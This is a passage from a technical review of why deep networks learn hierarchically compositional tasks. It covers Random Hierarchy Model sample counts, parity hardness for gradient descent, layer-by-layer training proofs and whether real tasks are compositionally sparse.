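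### How many examples the networks needed

Cagnetta and colleagues trained wide networks by gradient descent until the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. The labels contain no noise, so a network can fit them exactly without fitting noise.

The deep networks were convolutional, with $L$ hidden layers and patches that matched the groups of $s$ symbols. As the training set grew, their test error stayed near that of random guessing and then fell steeply. The number of examples needed to bring the error below a tenth of the guessing error was close to

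$$P^*=n_c\,m^L$$

across different values of $m$, $v$, $n_c$ and $L$. For $s=2$, $L=3$ and $m=n_c=v=8$, this is 4,096 examples out of $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Because $d=s^L$, we can also write $m^L$ as $d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, which is $d^3$ in this case. The number of examples is therefore polynomial in the input length, while the number of possible inputs is exponential.

| Levels $L$ | Input length $d$ | Deep network, $n_c m^L$ | All possible inputs |
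|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | $1.7\times10^7$ |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |

Matching the patches to the groups helped but was not essential. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture does not encode the grouping, seemed to need about $s^L$ times as many examples (8 times as many for $L=3$ and $s=2$), but the number needed was still polynomial in $d$.

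Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, even though they only had to reach 70% of the guessing error instead of 10%. This is the most direct evidence so far that shallow networks need more examples than deep ones on tree-shaped targets. But all the experiments used $L=s=2$, so the inputs had only four positions, as in the first row of the table. At that size the shallow requirement grows like $v^4$ and the deep one like $v^3$, and the measurements support this difference. The experiments did not vary the input length, so the claim that the shallow requirement grows exponentially with $d$ is an extrapolation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such tasks from roughly $m^L$ examples, but still describes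 the separation from shallow networks as a conjecture.

Depth did not help under lazy training. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with the kernel that describes it at infinite width, again for four positions. The kernel's error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs. With few examples, it did about as well as the ordinary network because it can also use local clues about the label. But it could not build new features from those clues, so its error stopped falling where the ordinary network's dropped. On these tasks, a network needs several layers and must also change its internal features during training.

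### How counting reveals the hidden symbols

The hidden symbols are not part of the network's input, but the network can recover them from how often each group of input symbols occurs with each label. In the small example, strings that begin with $bb$ or $ca$ always have label 1, and strings that begin with $ba$ or $ac$ always have label 2. Strings that begin with $ab$ or $cc$ are equally likely to have either label. Grouping the six pairs by these frequencies gives the three hidden symbols $C$, $B$ and $A$.

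Synonyms always have the same label frequencies, because the label affects them only through their shared hidden symbol. Groups with different meanings usually have different frequencies, because the random rules favour some symbols over others. With a limited sample, the learner has to distinguish these differences from chance variation.

We can estimate the signal and the sampling noise for the task with $s=2$, $L=3$ and $m=n_c=v=8$. Three successive choices among eight synonyms lead from a label to a given pair of neighbouring input positions, so there are $m^L=512$ routes. They end in $mv=64$ possible pairs of symbols, an average of eight routes per pair. The signal is the variation in this number between pairs, which is about $\sqrt8$, or 35% of the average, if the routes are roughly independent. With $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)=P/512$ have a given label and a given pair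 of symbols in those positions. For $P=4{,}096$ that is eight examples, and the noise, which is the random variation in this count, is also 35%. It is 71% with a quarter of the data and 18% with four times the data.

In general, the relative sizes of signal and noise are

$$\Big(\frac{m^L}{mv}\Big)^{-1/2}\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac{P}{n_cmv}\Big)^{-1/2},$$

and they are equal at $P=n_cm^L$, the number of examples that the deep networks needed. The vocabulary size cancels out. Each extra level multiplies the number of routes by $m$, which averages out more of the signal, so the learner needs $m$ times as many examples to detect it.

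Gradient descent can use these counts directly. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer that sees only the first group of $s$ symbols and has a separate input for each possible group. In the first training step, the response of hidden unit $h$ to a group $\mu$ changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n_c} a_{h,\alpha}\Big(\frac{\hat N(\mu;\alpha)}{P}-\frac{\hat N(\mu)}{n_cP}\Big).$$

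Here $\hat N(\mu)$ is the number of training examples with group $\mu$, $\hat N(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number that also have label $\alpha$, and $a_{h,\alpha}$ is the weight from the unit to that label's output. With enough data, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the unit responds to them almost identically. The next layer then receives a string of $s^{L-1}$ hidden symbols from a hierarchy with one fewer level. By the same formula, that problem requires only $n_cm^{L-1}$ examples, so a training set large enough for the bottom level is also large enough for the levels above it.

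Measurements on full networks agree with this account. One test was to swap every group in an input for a random synonym and divide the resulting change in the second layer's output by the difference in that output between two unrelated inputs. This ratio fell from near one to near zero at about $n_cm^L$ training examples. Later layers also became insensitive to higher-level synonyms at this same sample size, whatever the level.

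An algorithm that alternates gradient steps with explicit clustering of the responses needs about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, rather than $n_cm^L$, because it compares the frequencies of all labels at once. For the eight-symbol task, it needs about 1,450 examples instead of 4,096.

Composition without these correlations is not enough for a network to generalise. In a control experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every group occurred equally often with every label. The target was still a tree of small functions, and the network's architecture matched that tree, but its error stayed close to random guessing, particularly for $v>2$, even when it trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With $v=m=n_c=2$, this control task is the parity function, which even a small shallow network can represent. The approximation theorems apply equally to the tasks with and without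 correlations, so they cannot explain why training succeeds on one and fails on the other.

### Adding empty positions

In an image, small shifts of the parts usually leave the label unchanged, but in the Random Hierarchy Model every symbol has a fixed position. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, introduced the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model to allow such shifts. At every level, each symbol can occupy any position in a block of $s_0+1$ positions, and the other $s_0$ are empty. An empty position expands only into empty positions.

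With $s_0=1$, the string $abba$ from the earlier example might become

$$a00b\;\;0000\;\;0000\;\;0ba0 .$$

The input has 16 positions, four of which carry information. Moving a letter within its block of two does not change the label. In general, the input length is $(s(s_0+1))^L$, and $s^L$ positions carry information.

Any position may carry information in one example and be empty in the next, so this sparsity differs from having few informative inputs. It also differs from having few large coefficients in an expansion. The model therefore combines composition with sparse data but does not test the sparse-expansion explanation.

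Tomasini and Wyart compared convolutional networks with locally connected networks, which have the same small patches but separate weights at every position. Up to factors that do not depend on $s_0$, the numbers of examples needed were

$$(s_0+1)^L\,n_cm^L\ \text{without weight sharing, and}\ (s_0+1)^2\,n_cm^L\ \text{with it.}$$

The next table gives the values of these formulas for $s=2$, $L=3$ and $m=n_c=8$, with the remaining factors set to one. Eight positions carry information in every row.

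| Empty positions per symbol $s_0$ | Input length | Without weight sharing | With weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 64 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 512 | 262,144 | 65,536 |

A counting argument explains the first formula. A given symbol appears at the position of an unshared weight in only a fraction $(s_0+1)^{-L}$ of the examples, so detecting the same correlations takes $(s_0+1)^L$ times as many examples. Shared weights combine information from many positions, so we would expect the corresponding factor for them not to grow with $L$. Why that factor is quadratic in $s_0+1$ remains unexplained. The two exponents are equal when $L=2$, so distinguishing the formulas requires deeper hierarchies.

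Tomasini and Wyart conclude that greater sparsity makes a task easier when the input length is fixed. With 64 positions, $s=2$ and $m=n_c=8$, a hierarchy without empty positions needs about 2.1 million examples, while one with $s_0=1$ needs 32,768 without weight sharing. The sparser task needs fewer examples only because it has three levels instead of six. If the number of levels stays the same, empty positions always increase the number of examples needed.

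The networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same sample size at which they learned the task. All shifted versions of all synonyms of a hidden symbol have the same correlation with the label, so a network that groups them by this correlation becomes insensitive to both changes at once. Tomasini and Wyart suggest that this explains why accuracy is linked to shift insensitivity in networks trained on real images.

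### Hierarchical targets that stay hard

A random deep convolutional network might seem an obvious source of hierarchical targets. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied targets of this kind in the limit of infinite width. They proved that no method can learn such a target with an error that shrinks faster than

$$n^{-3/d_{\text{eff}}},$$

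where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the dimension of the whole input after normalising each small patch. At $d_{\text{eff}}=100$, halving the error takes about $10^{10}$ times as many examples. A student network with exactly the same architecture as the one that produced the target faces the same limit.

The likely reason is that these targets are hierarchical but not compositionally sparse. Each node of the tree in the Random Hierarchy Model passes on one of $v$ symbols, whereas each node in an infinitely wide network passes on the outputs of infinitely many units. The units above can therefore combine unlimited detail about their part of the input, and the target retains components that depend on all the inputs together in a complicated way.

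The same paper has a more favourable result for lazy training, which can exploit locality when the target depends on only a small group of adjacent inputs. In that case, the kernel of a deep convolutional network learns the target at a rate set by the size of the group, even if the group's location is not specified in advance. Lazy training fails on the Random Hierarchy Model when the label depends on many regions at once.

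### Uneven rules and next-token prediction

In the original model every synonym is equally common, and the error drops sharply at one sample size. Words in real text have very uneven frequencies, and the errors of large models usually fall gradually, as a power of the sample size. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the $k$-th most common synonym at one level occur with a frequency $f_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. With $n_c=v$, the network then needs about

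$$\frac{v\,m^{L-1}}{f_k}$$

examples to recognise that synonym. For equal frequencies, $f_k=1/m$ and this is the old formula. For unequal ones, the network learns the common synonyms first and keeps making mistakes on strings that contain a rare one. Once $P$ is well above $vm^{L-1}$, the classification error falls like $P^{-a/(1+a)}$. At $a=1$, halving the error takes four times as many examples. The hierarchy determines how many examples the network needs before this decline begins, but the frequencies alone determine its exponent. A similar curve from a real classifier would therefore say little about the depth of its task.

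Language models learn without labels by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this task in which the network predicts the last symbol of a string from all the others. The network learns in steps, first using the nearest symbols and then larger parts of the tree. The squared correlation between the last symbol and another shrinks by a factor of $m$ for every link on the path between them. Moving their closest shared ancestor up one level adds two links, so a transformer, the standard architecture for language, needs about $m^2$ times as many examples to learn each further level.

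A convolutional network needs only about $m$ times as many. It applies the same weights everywhere, so once it has learned to recognise the hidden symbols near the end of the string, it can recognise them in distant parts too. These hidden symbols are closer in the tree to the last symbol than the input symbols below them are, and they correlate more strongly with it. Each further level multiplies the remaining avoidable loss by $m/v^{s-1}$. With $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, this factor is a quarter, so halving the loss takes about four times as many examples for the transformer and twice as many for the convolutional network. Measured curves for networks of depth four followed both predictions. Locally connected networks improved as fast as the convolutional ones for two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate.

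Weight sharing therefore changes the exponent in this task, although it did not in the parameter counts for binary trees. In the paper on uneven rules, Cagnetta and colleagues found that, unlike in classification, uneven frequencies leave the exponent unchanged here, so the hierarchy sets it. The frequencies do alter the details of the next-token curve and its final level. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, extends the theory to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and finds that they too can learn these hierarchies from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the input length. These extensions compare deep architectures with one another, so they add no evidence about shallow networks.

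All of these tasks use the same tree shape for every input, whereas the structure of real sentences varies. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) think the relevance of such models to real language has not been explored enough. In *What's in a Tree?*, they built a tree-shaped model that learns its hidden features from text. On a collection of simple stories, its next-token predictions were close to the best achievable for contexts of up to about eight tokens, but worse than those of deep transformers for longer contexts.

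## Whether gradient descent can find the composition

The fast rates for composed targets hold for networks whose training error is close to the lowest possible. Finding such a network is a separate problem, because a sample can contain enough information to determine the target even when no efficient algorithm can compute the target from it.

### Enough examples, too long a search

A logic circuit of polynomial size is compositionally sparse if every gate takes two inputs, with the gates as its constituents. For 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, there are at most about $2^{24{,}200}$ circuits, because each gate computes one of 16 functions and has fewer than 1,100 possible sources for each input. By a standard counting bound, any such circuit that fits 1.7 million noiseless examples almost certainly has an error below 1%. But finding one by trial and error could take $2^{24{,}200}$ attempts.

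Danhofer and colleagues restate a 1986 theorem of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali as follows. If one-way functions exist, then there is a polynomial $p$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every circuit with at most $p(d)$ gates from examples, however the algorithm represents its predictions. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. Cryptographers can use them to build small circuits with a secret key, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. No efficient algorithm can learn to predict these outputs, because doing so would distinguish them from coin flips.

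This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how hard typical composed targets are to learn. But unless cryptography is broken, it rules out any theorem that gradient descent efficiently learns every compositionally sparse function.

### Parity

Parity, the product of $k$ of the $d$ inputs, each $\pm1$, is hard for gradient descent to learn, even though it involves no secret key and a small shallow network can represent it. But Gaussian elimination can find the product from a number of examples proportional to $d$. If we write $-1$ as 1 and $+1$ as 0, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in $d$ unknowns, which record whether each input belongs to the product.

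Gradient descent fails on $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ because computing only part of the product does not improve the network's predictions. The partial product $x_1x_2$ is 1 for half of all inputs, and the full product is 1 for exactly half of those. The same holds for every group that leaves out at least one of the four inputs.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A unit's gradient depends on the average, over all inputs, of the parity on the side of the crease where the unit is active. For random Gaussian weights, the mean square of this average is below $6e^{-k/4}$, so at $k=200$ its typical size is at most about $3\times10^{-11}$. The theorem concerns gradient descent with a little random noise added at every step, and with such small gradients the weights move almost at random. The proof uses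 exact averages over all possible inputs, so more data would not help.

The theorem's constants are conservative, and in practice training fails on much smaller products than the theorem covers. For a million steps, noise of variance one and a network just wide enough to express the target, the theorem applies only to products of about 2,200 inputs or more. In an experiment in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), a shallow network with $10d$ hidden units did no better than guessing at around $d=30$, on products of randomly chosen inputs.

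*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even deep networks cannot learn parities in polynomial time by gradient descent with small amounts of noise. Stochastic gradient descent can learn them from a specially constructed starting point, but Shoshani and Shamir explain that such constructions make the network carry out elimination itself.

Neither sparsity nor hierarchical composition predicts this failure, because parity has both properties. Its expansion in products of inputs has a single term, the fewest possible, and it is also a composition of two-input functions.

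### A foothold at every stage

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identified a structure that makes large products learnable. A simple example is

$$f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\cdots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

With 100 inputs, the last term could involve any of about $1.7\times10^{13}$ groups of ten. But $x_1$ correlates with the output by itself, so a learner can find it first. It can then multiply $x_1$ by each of the other inputs and discover that $x_1x_2$ correlates too. Finding all ten inputs this way takes at most 955 tests.

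A function has the staircase property if, for each large product of inputs it contains, it also contains a chain of smaller products leading up to it. Abbe and colleagues proved that a gradient-based method that trains one layer at a time learns such functions in polynomial time, with each layer combining features from the layers below. In their experiments, standard residual networks also learned staircase functions with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

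Staircases do not settle whether depth is necessary, because a shallow network can also use the lower steps that make a staircase easy to learn. Abbe and two co-authors later found a closely related property that is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for networks with one hidden layer to learn sparse functions by stochastic gradient descent.

Results for networks with two hidden layers come closer to an advantage for depth. Earlier work had considered targets $g(x^\top Ax)$, which apply a function of one variable to a quadratic form. According to Dandi and colleagues, successive papers reduced the number of examples that such networks need from about $d^4$ to about $d^2$, but kept the first layer fixed. Dandi and colleagues train every layer. One of their targets is

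$$f(x)=\tanh\Big(\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,P(w_j^\top x)\Big),\qquad k=\sqrt d,$$

where the inputs are Gaussian, the $w_j$ are unknown perpendicular directions, the $a_j$ are random numbers, and $P$ is a polynomial with a quadratic and a cubic part. The first layer finds the $k$ directions from about $dk$ examples. The second then needs about $k^3$ examples to learn the sum, and fitting the tanh takes a number that does not grow with $d$. For $d=10{,}000$, there are 100 directions, and each of the first two stages takes about a million examples.

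A kernel method needs about $d^2=10^8$ examples for the quadratic part of this target alone. A shallow network can find the directions, but then has to fit the tanh as a function of 100 variables. The expansion of the tanh in those variables contains terms of degree six and higher, and by the same kind of count, fitting the degree-six terms takes roughly $100^6=10^{12}$ examples.

The target gives gradient descent a usable signal at both stages, because tanh rises with the sum and the sum responds to each direction. The proof trains the layers one after another, but Dandi and colleagues saw the same reduction in dimension in simulations that trained all layers together. They also define deeper targets, for which their analysis gives only a partial guarantee.

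### Training layer by layer on the Random Hierarchy Model

For a Random Hierarchy Model with $L$ levels and $m$ synonyms per symbol, Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with one layer per level can learn the labels from

$$m^{(1+o(1))L}$$

examples, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as the input gets longer. This agrees with the growth in $L$ that experiments had found.

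The proof relies on three conditions. First, the output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, which is not true of parity. Second, a lower layer trained to fit the signal from the output must not pick up spurious detail about the higher levels, because training layer by layer cannot repair such an error later. Third, the lower-level features must be weakly identifiable, so that a layer that fits the signal also produces features the next layer can use. Ren and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for learning a hierarchy one layer at a time.

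Each layer of the network applies a large set of fixed random waves to a group of $s$ symbols and multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights. The layers are trained one at a time from the bottom up, each to predict the label directly from the first group at its level, using least squares with a penalty on the weights. The best prediction is the probability of each label given that group. Synonyms have identical label probabilities, so the layer maps them to nearly the same point.

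Groups that are not synonyms end up at different points. As in the experiments, the signal weakens with every level between a group and the label, so separating groups $l$ levels below the label takes about $m^l$ examples. For $m=8$ and $L=3$, the bottom layer needs 512 examples, the middle one 64 and the top one 8, so the bottom layer accounts for most of the total.

The random waves in the next layer then map distant points to nearly perpendicular vectors and keep close points together, which is almost the same as replacing each cluster of synonyms with a clean symbol. Small errors in one layer therefore do not build up in the next, and the accuracy a layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy the layer above needs.

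The count above leaves out factors that matter for small tasks. With a vocabulary of eight symbols and groups of two, the full bound is about 12.6 million examples, even if we set its logarithms and unknown constants to one. Networks in the experiments needed 4,096 examples, and only 16.8 million different inputs exist. The theorem describes how the requirement grows, and the omitted factors become minor only for very long inputs.

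The method also benefits from an architecture that matches the grouping of the symbols, and each layer solves a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each layer is a linear estimator on its own inputs, but the network as a whole is not, because the inputs to the upper layers depend on the labels used to train the lower ones. The claim that shallow networks fail on this task is still a conjecture.

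### Predicting internal representations

The $m^L$ scaling arises because the label is far from the bottom of the tree, but a different training signal can be closer. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies networks that learn without labels by predicting their own internal representations, or latents, of hidden parts of the input.

Their simplest algorithm takes each group of $s$ visible symbols and records how often each symbol occurs in a neighbouring group with the same grandparent in the tree. Synonyms have the same frequencies, so clustering the groups by these frequencies recovers the hidden symbols one level up. The algorithm then replaces each group with its cluster's name and repeats the procedure on the shorter string. At every level, the path between a group and its prediction target involves three rules, so the signal does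 not weaken as the algorithm moves up the tree. Under assumptions that random rules tend to satisfy, about $vm^3$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover every level below the label, where $v$ is the vocabulary size.

Predicting visible symbols doesn't have this advantage, because the target stays at the bottom of the tree and each further level weakens the correlation. The next table compares the requirements for $m=4$, with 16 symbols and labels and constants set to one.

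| Levels $L$ | Predicting labels, $n_cm^L$ | Predicting visible symbols, $vm^{L+1}$ | Predicting latents, $vm^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 8 | $1.0\times10^6$ | $4.2\times10^6$ | 1,024 |

The last column does not include the labels themselves, which take roughly another $vm$, or 64, labelled examples.

Korchinski and colleagues also built a neural network from a stack of modules that predict and cluster, and trained it by gradient descent. The number of examples it needed grew like $m^{2.9}$ and did not change between three and seven levels. They found a similar exponent, 2.8, for data2vec, an existing method in which a network predicts the averaged internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself. Transformers of the same size that predicted masked symbols followed the slower law. The theoretical explanation of the data2vec result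 rests on two assumptions about training, one of which the researchers checked numerically.

So the same composed target can be easy or hard for a deep network to learn, depending on what the network has to predict. These comparisons do not include shallow networks.

### Supplying the intermediate answers

A teacher can also provide the intermediate results. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers a task with many yes-or-no labels, such as "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels each depend on the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the inputs, and each later label depends in the same way on simpler labels. Every training example includes the correct answer for every label, but the learner is not told the order of the hierarchy.

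Daniely proved that a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before, learns all the labels from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time. Training goes through the layers in order. In each layer, the inner weights stay at random values and only the outer ones change, so every step is a convex problem. The first layer learns the simplest labels, and later layers use its predictions to learn the next ones.

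The predictions need some cleaning up in between. A layer may output 0.5 where the correct answer is 1, which has the right sign but is too inaccurate for the next level. Further layers can apply a correction such as

$$q(z)=1.5z-0.5z^3,$$

which moves 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 and then to 0.98. The proof allows for much slower progress. If each label is a product of two simpler ones, its formula requires about 1,900 layers per level of the hierarchy for a million examples.

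Daniely's hierarchies can be much deeper than those in earlier results of this kind. Circuits of logarithmic depth can compute all the earlier targets, and a network of depth two is enough for nearly all of them, whereas the new class includes targets that need polynomial depth. For any circuit of polynomial size, there is a learnable hierarchy in which the circuit's output is one of the labels. This does not contradict the cryptographic theorem, because the learner in that theorem receives only the final output. Parity also becomes easy to learn if the labels include the partial products, since each label is then a product of two simpler ones.

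Daniely argues that human teachers naturally supply such labels. In his model, the teacher's brain is a layered circuit, and each extra label is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons. A learnable hierarchy appears with enough labels, but the number needed is large. For 100 neurons per layer, three-neuron votes and all possible inputs, the formula gives about 62,000 labels per layer, with constants and logarithms set to one.

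The main limitation is the assumption that each example comes with all its correct labels. A photograph of a dog is usually labelled only "dog", without "animal", "fur" and everything else that applies. It is an open problem whether gradient descent on neural networks still succeeds when each example has only one of its correct labels. The proof also uses an unusual loss function.

Step-by-step text is another way to supply intermediate answers. A language model that writes out a solution feeds each predicted token back in as input for the next prediction. For the parity of 30 inputs, the text could list the running product after each input. Each entry depends on only two earlier values, so the model has to learn a two-input function and apply it 29 times. Training on this text also provides a signal for every entry, rather than only for the final answer.

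This also changes the role of depth. Danhofer and colleagues cite a theorem by Malach that every efficiently computable function has a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. Repeated prediction performs the composition, so the predictor needs no hidden layers. However, the dataset has to contain suitable intermediate steps, and writing them down requires knowing the decomposition. Errors can also accumulate. If each of the 29 steps is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about 75% of the solutions contain no mistakes. It remains unclear how much intermediate supervision is needed to learn without exponential resources.

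### Regression rates for gradient descent

Some error rates for smooth regression, the setting of the composition theorems, now include the optimisation error. In *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) start with a wide, fully connected network, keep only a few random incoming connections for each unit beyond the first hidden layer, and train the remaining weights by gradient descent with small steps. For $p$-smooth targets, the error shrinks at Stone's rate, $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

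If the inputs lie on or very near a surface of dimension $d^*$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. With eight inputs near a three-dimensional surface and smoothness 2, the rate improves from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-4/7}$. The network escapes the curse of dimensionality because of the low dimension of the data, and the theorem does not use any composition in the target. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, by the same three researchers, describes it as unknown whether networks trained by gradient descent can benefit from hierarchical composition in this setting without the network or the number of steps growing exponentially with the sample size.

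The reason may be that the proof approximates training by gradient descent on a linearised network, much as in lazy training. In closely related proofs, the relevant inner weights stay close to their random starting values, so training mainly adjusts how the network combines random features. To exploit the target's nested structure, the inner layers would have to learn its constituent functions. An earlier result by Kohler and Krzyżak does cover sums of rough functions that each depend on a few inputs, but these sums involve no nesting.

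The required network is also far too large to build. For eight inputs and smoothness 2, the width has to grow faster than $n$ to the power of 18 billion, and the error bound includes $\log n$ to the power of 131. The network still counts as polynomial-size, and the rate still counts as optimal up to logarithms.

Kohler and colleagues tested a practical version on a target with one input and a single jump. With 400 examples at the higher of two noise levels, the median squared error was 0.0035 for the pruned network and 0.0033 for a smoothing spline. It was 0.0037 for ordinary networks with three hidden layers, but 0.0178 for those with one. The shallow networks' error had barely fallen from 0.0199 at 100 examples, so the problem was probably training rather than a shortage of data. One hidden layer can represent this target well, and with a single input, composition has no high dimension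 to reduce. Deeper networks may therefore do better in some comparisons only because they are easier to train.

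## Whether real tasks are compositional and sparse

So far, mathematicians and experimenters have chosen targets that fit one explanation or the other. Evidence about real tasks can come from the data or from networks trained on them, but the networks are weaker evidence because their behaviour also reflects their architecture and training. Some proponents of composition argue, without relying on measurements, that any task a computer can perform in reasonable time must be compositionally sparse.

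### From a program to a sparse graph

Poggio and Fraser (2024) state this as a theorem in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, and Danhofer and colleagues give a short proof for functions of bits. A function is efficiently computable if some program computes it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The proof turns a run of that program into a graph.

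Suppose the program runs on a Turing machine, which has a row of memory cells and a head that reads and changes one cell at a time. We can make a table by writing out the row after each step, one below another. If each cell also records whether the head is there and what state the machine is in, its new content depends only on its own old content and that of its two neighbours. A few logic gates can therefore compute each entry from three earlier ones. A run of 1,000 steps involves about 1,000 cells, so the table has about a million entries. A more careful construction needs only about $T\log T$ gates for $T$ steps, or about 10,000 here if we ignore constants. Any gate with many inputs can be replaced by a tree of two-input gates, so the program becomes a polynomial number of constituents with two inputs each.

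The theorem is less informative about a single task. As Poggio and Fraser note, "polynomially many" makes sense only for a family of functions whose number of inputs grows. A classifier for photographs of one fixed size has one graph, and the theorem doesn't limit its size. The graph of a 1,000-step program can also have 1,000 levels, far more than the number of layers in most networks. And the theorem doesn't show that depth is necessary, since some efficiently computable functions, such as the sum of the inputs, don't need a deep network.

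Poggio and Fraser also claim the converse, that a computable function with a sparse graph is efficiently computable. This needs the extra condition that an efficient program can produce the graph for each input size, because small graphs can exist without such a program.

### Real-valued functions and smoothness

The regression theorems concern real-valued functions with smooth constituents. Poggio (2025) connects them with circuits in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* by rounding each input to $n$ bits and requiring an output accurate to $m$ bits. An efficient program then gives a graph of polynomial size for each choice of $n$ and $m$. But higher precision requires a new graph, whereas Schmidt-Hieber's rates assume one fixed composition whose constituents keep the same smoothness as the sample grows.

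The bits are not smooth functions of the input either. The function $f(x)=x$ is as smooth as a function can be, but computing it from bits means writing

$$x=\frac{b_1(x)}{2}+\frac{b_2(x)}{4}+\frac{b_3(x)}{8}+\cdots,$$

where $b_1$ jumps at $x=1/2$ and $b_n$ jumps $2^n-1$ times between 0 and 1. The twentieth bit jumps about a million times. These constituents have smoothness zero, so the rate theorems say nothing useful about this decomposition.

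Poggio replaces each gate with a smooth function that agrees with it on bits, such as $xy$ for AND, but a continuous version of $b_n$ must still rise from 0 to 1 within a distance of $2^{-n}$. Errors can also grow from one level to the next, as they do with any steep constituents. With 50 levels that can each double an error, his bound on the final error is about $3\times10^{16}$ times the error made at one level. ReLU subnetworks can avoid this growth by computing the gates exactly on bits, so the conclusion about network size still holds, but the fast learning rates do not follow.

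Poggio and Fraser require the whole function to be Lipschitz, but the example $f(x)=x$ shows that its constituents may still not be Lipschitz. They conclude that statisticians such as Bauer and Kohler no longer need to assume a hierarchical target. However, Bauer and Kohler's rate depends on the smoothness of the constituents, which Poggio and Fraser's theorem does not guarantee. A real task may have a smoother decomposition, but that would need separate evidence.

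The theorem does not support the sparse-expansion explanation. A target built as a binary tree with eight inputs of $\pm1$ has only seven constituents. If each constituent is a general combination $a+bu+cv+euv$ of its two inputs, multiplying everything out can produce all 256 possible products of the inputs, which is the longest possible expansion.

Measurements of sparsity in natural images do not show that the function a classifier must learn is sparse. They show that a photograph has few large wavelet coefficients when we treat its brightness as a function of two coordinates. The classifier's target function takes thousands of pixel values and returns a label, and it could have a complicated expansion even if every photograph has a simple one.

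### A property that is too common

Compositional sparsity in this sense cannot explain why some tasks are easier to learn than others, because hard tasks have it too. Parity and the cryptographic functions that no efficient algorithm can learn are all efficiently computable, so they are compositionally sparse. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) points out that every function realised by an AI model has a compositionally sparse representation, since the model runs on a digital computer. That includes the functions computed by kernel machines and by networks that have memorised random labels.

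Danhofer and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe compositional sparsity as necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning, and they list as an open question which graphs a network can discover from data. They reply that real tasks may belong to easier subclasses, such as staircase functions or polynomials with few terms. For polynomials with $s$ terms in $d$ Boolean inputs, they cite a method that needs on the order of $s^2d$ examples, but this method uses convex optimisation and does not need a neural network.

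Poggio and Fraser likewise call finding the sparse graph perhaps the main challenge in machine learning. Convolutional networks have a suitable graph built in, and Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers learn one by attending to a few relevant words at a time. In a 2026 essay, Poggio adds that training may need dense networks with many surplus parameters to find the sparse solution. But he also argues that gradient-based training avoids the curse of dimensionality because the number of parameters is not exponential. Parity is a counterexample, because small networks can represent it but gradient descent fails to find them.

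These replies make the explanation more plausible by narrowing it. The success of deep networks would then depend on the extra property that makes a graph learnable, and the computability theorem is not evidence that real tasks have that property.

### Sensitivity to small deformations

In the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, networks became insensitive to small shifts as they learned the task. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, looked for a similar link on real photographs. They generated random smooth deformations $\tau$ that typically move the image by about one pixel, and random noise $\eta$ that changes the pixel values by the same total amount. For a network $f$, they measured

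$$R_f=\frac{\operatorname{median}\,\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{median}\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2}.$$

Untrained networks had an $R_f$ of about 1. Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 well-known architectures on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, five times each, and measured $R_f$ on 500 test images per network. The logarithms of $R_f$ and test error had a correlation of 0.97, and the error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, which gives 2% for an $R_f$ of 0.01 and 20% for an $R_f$ of 1.

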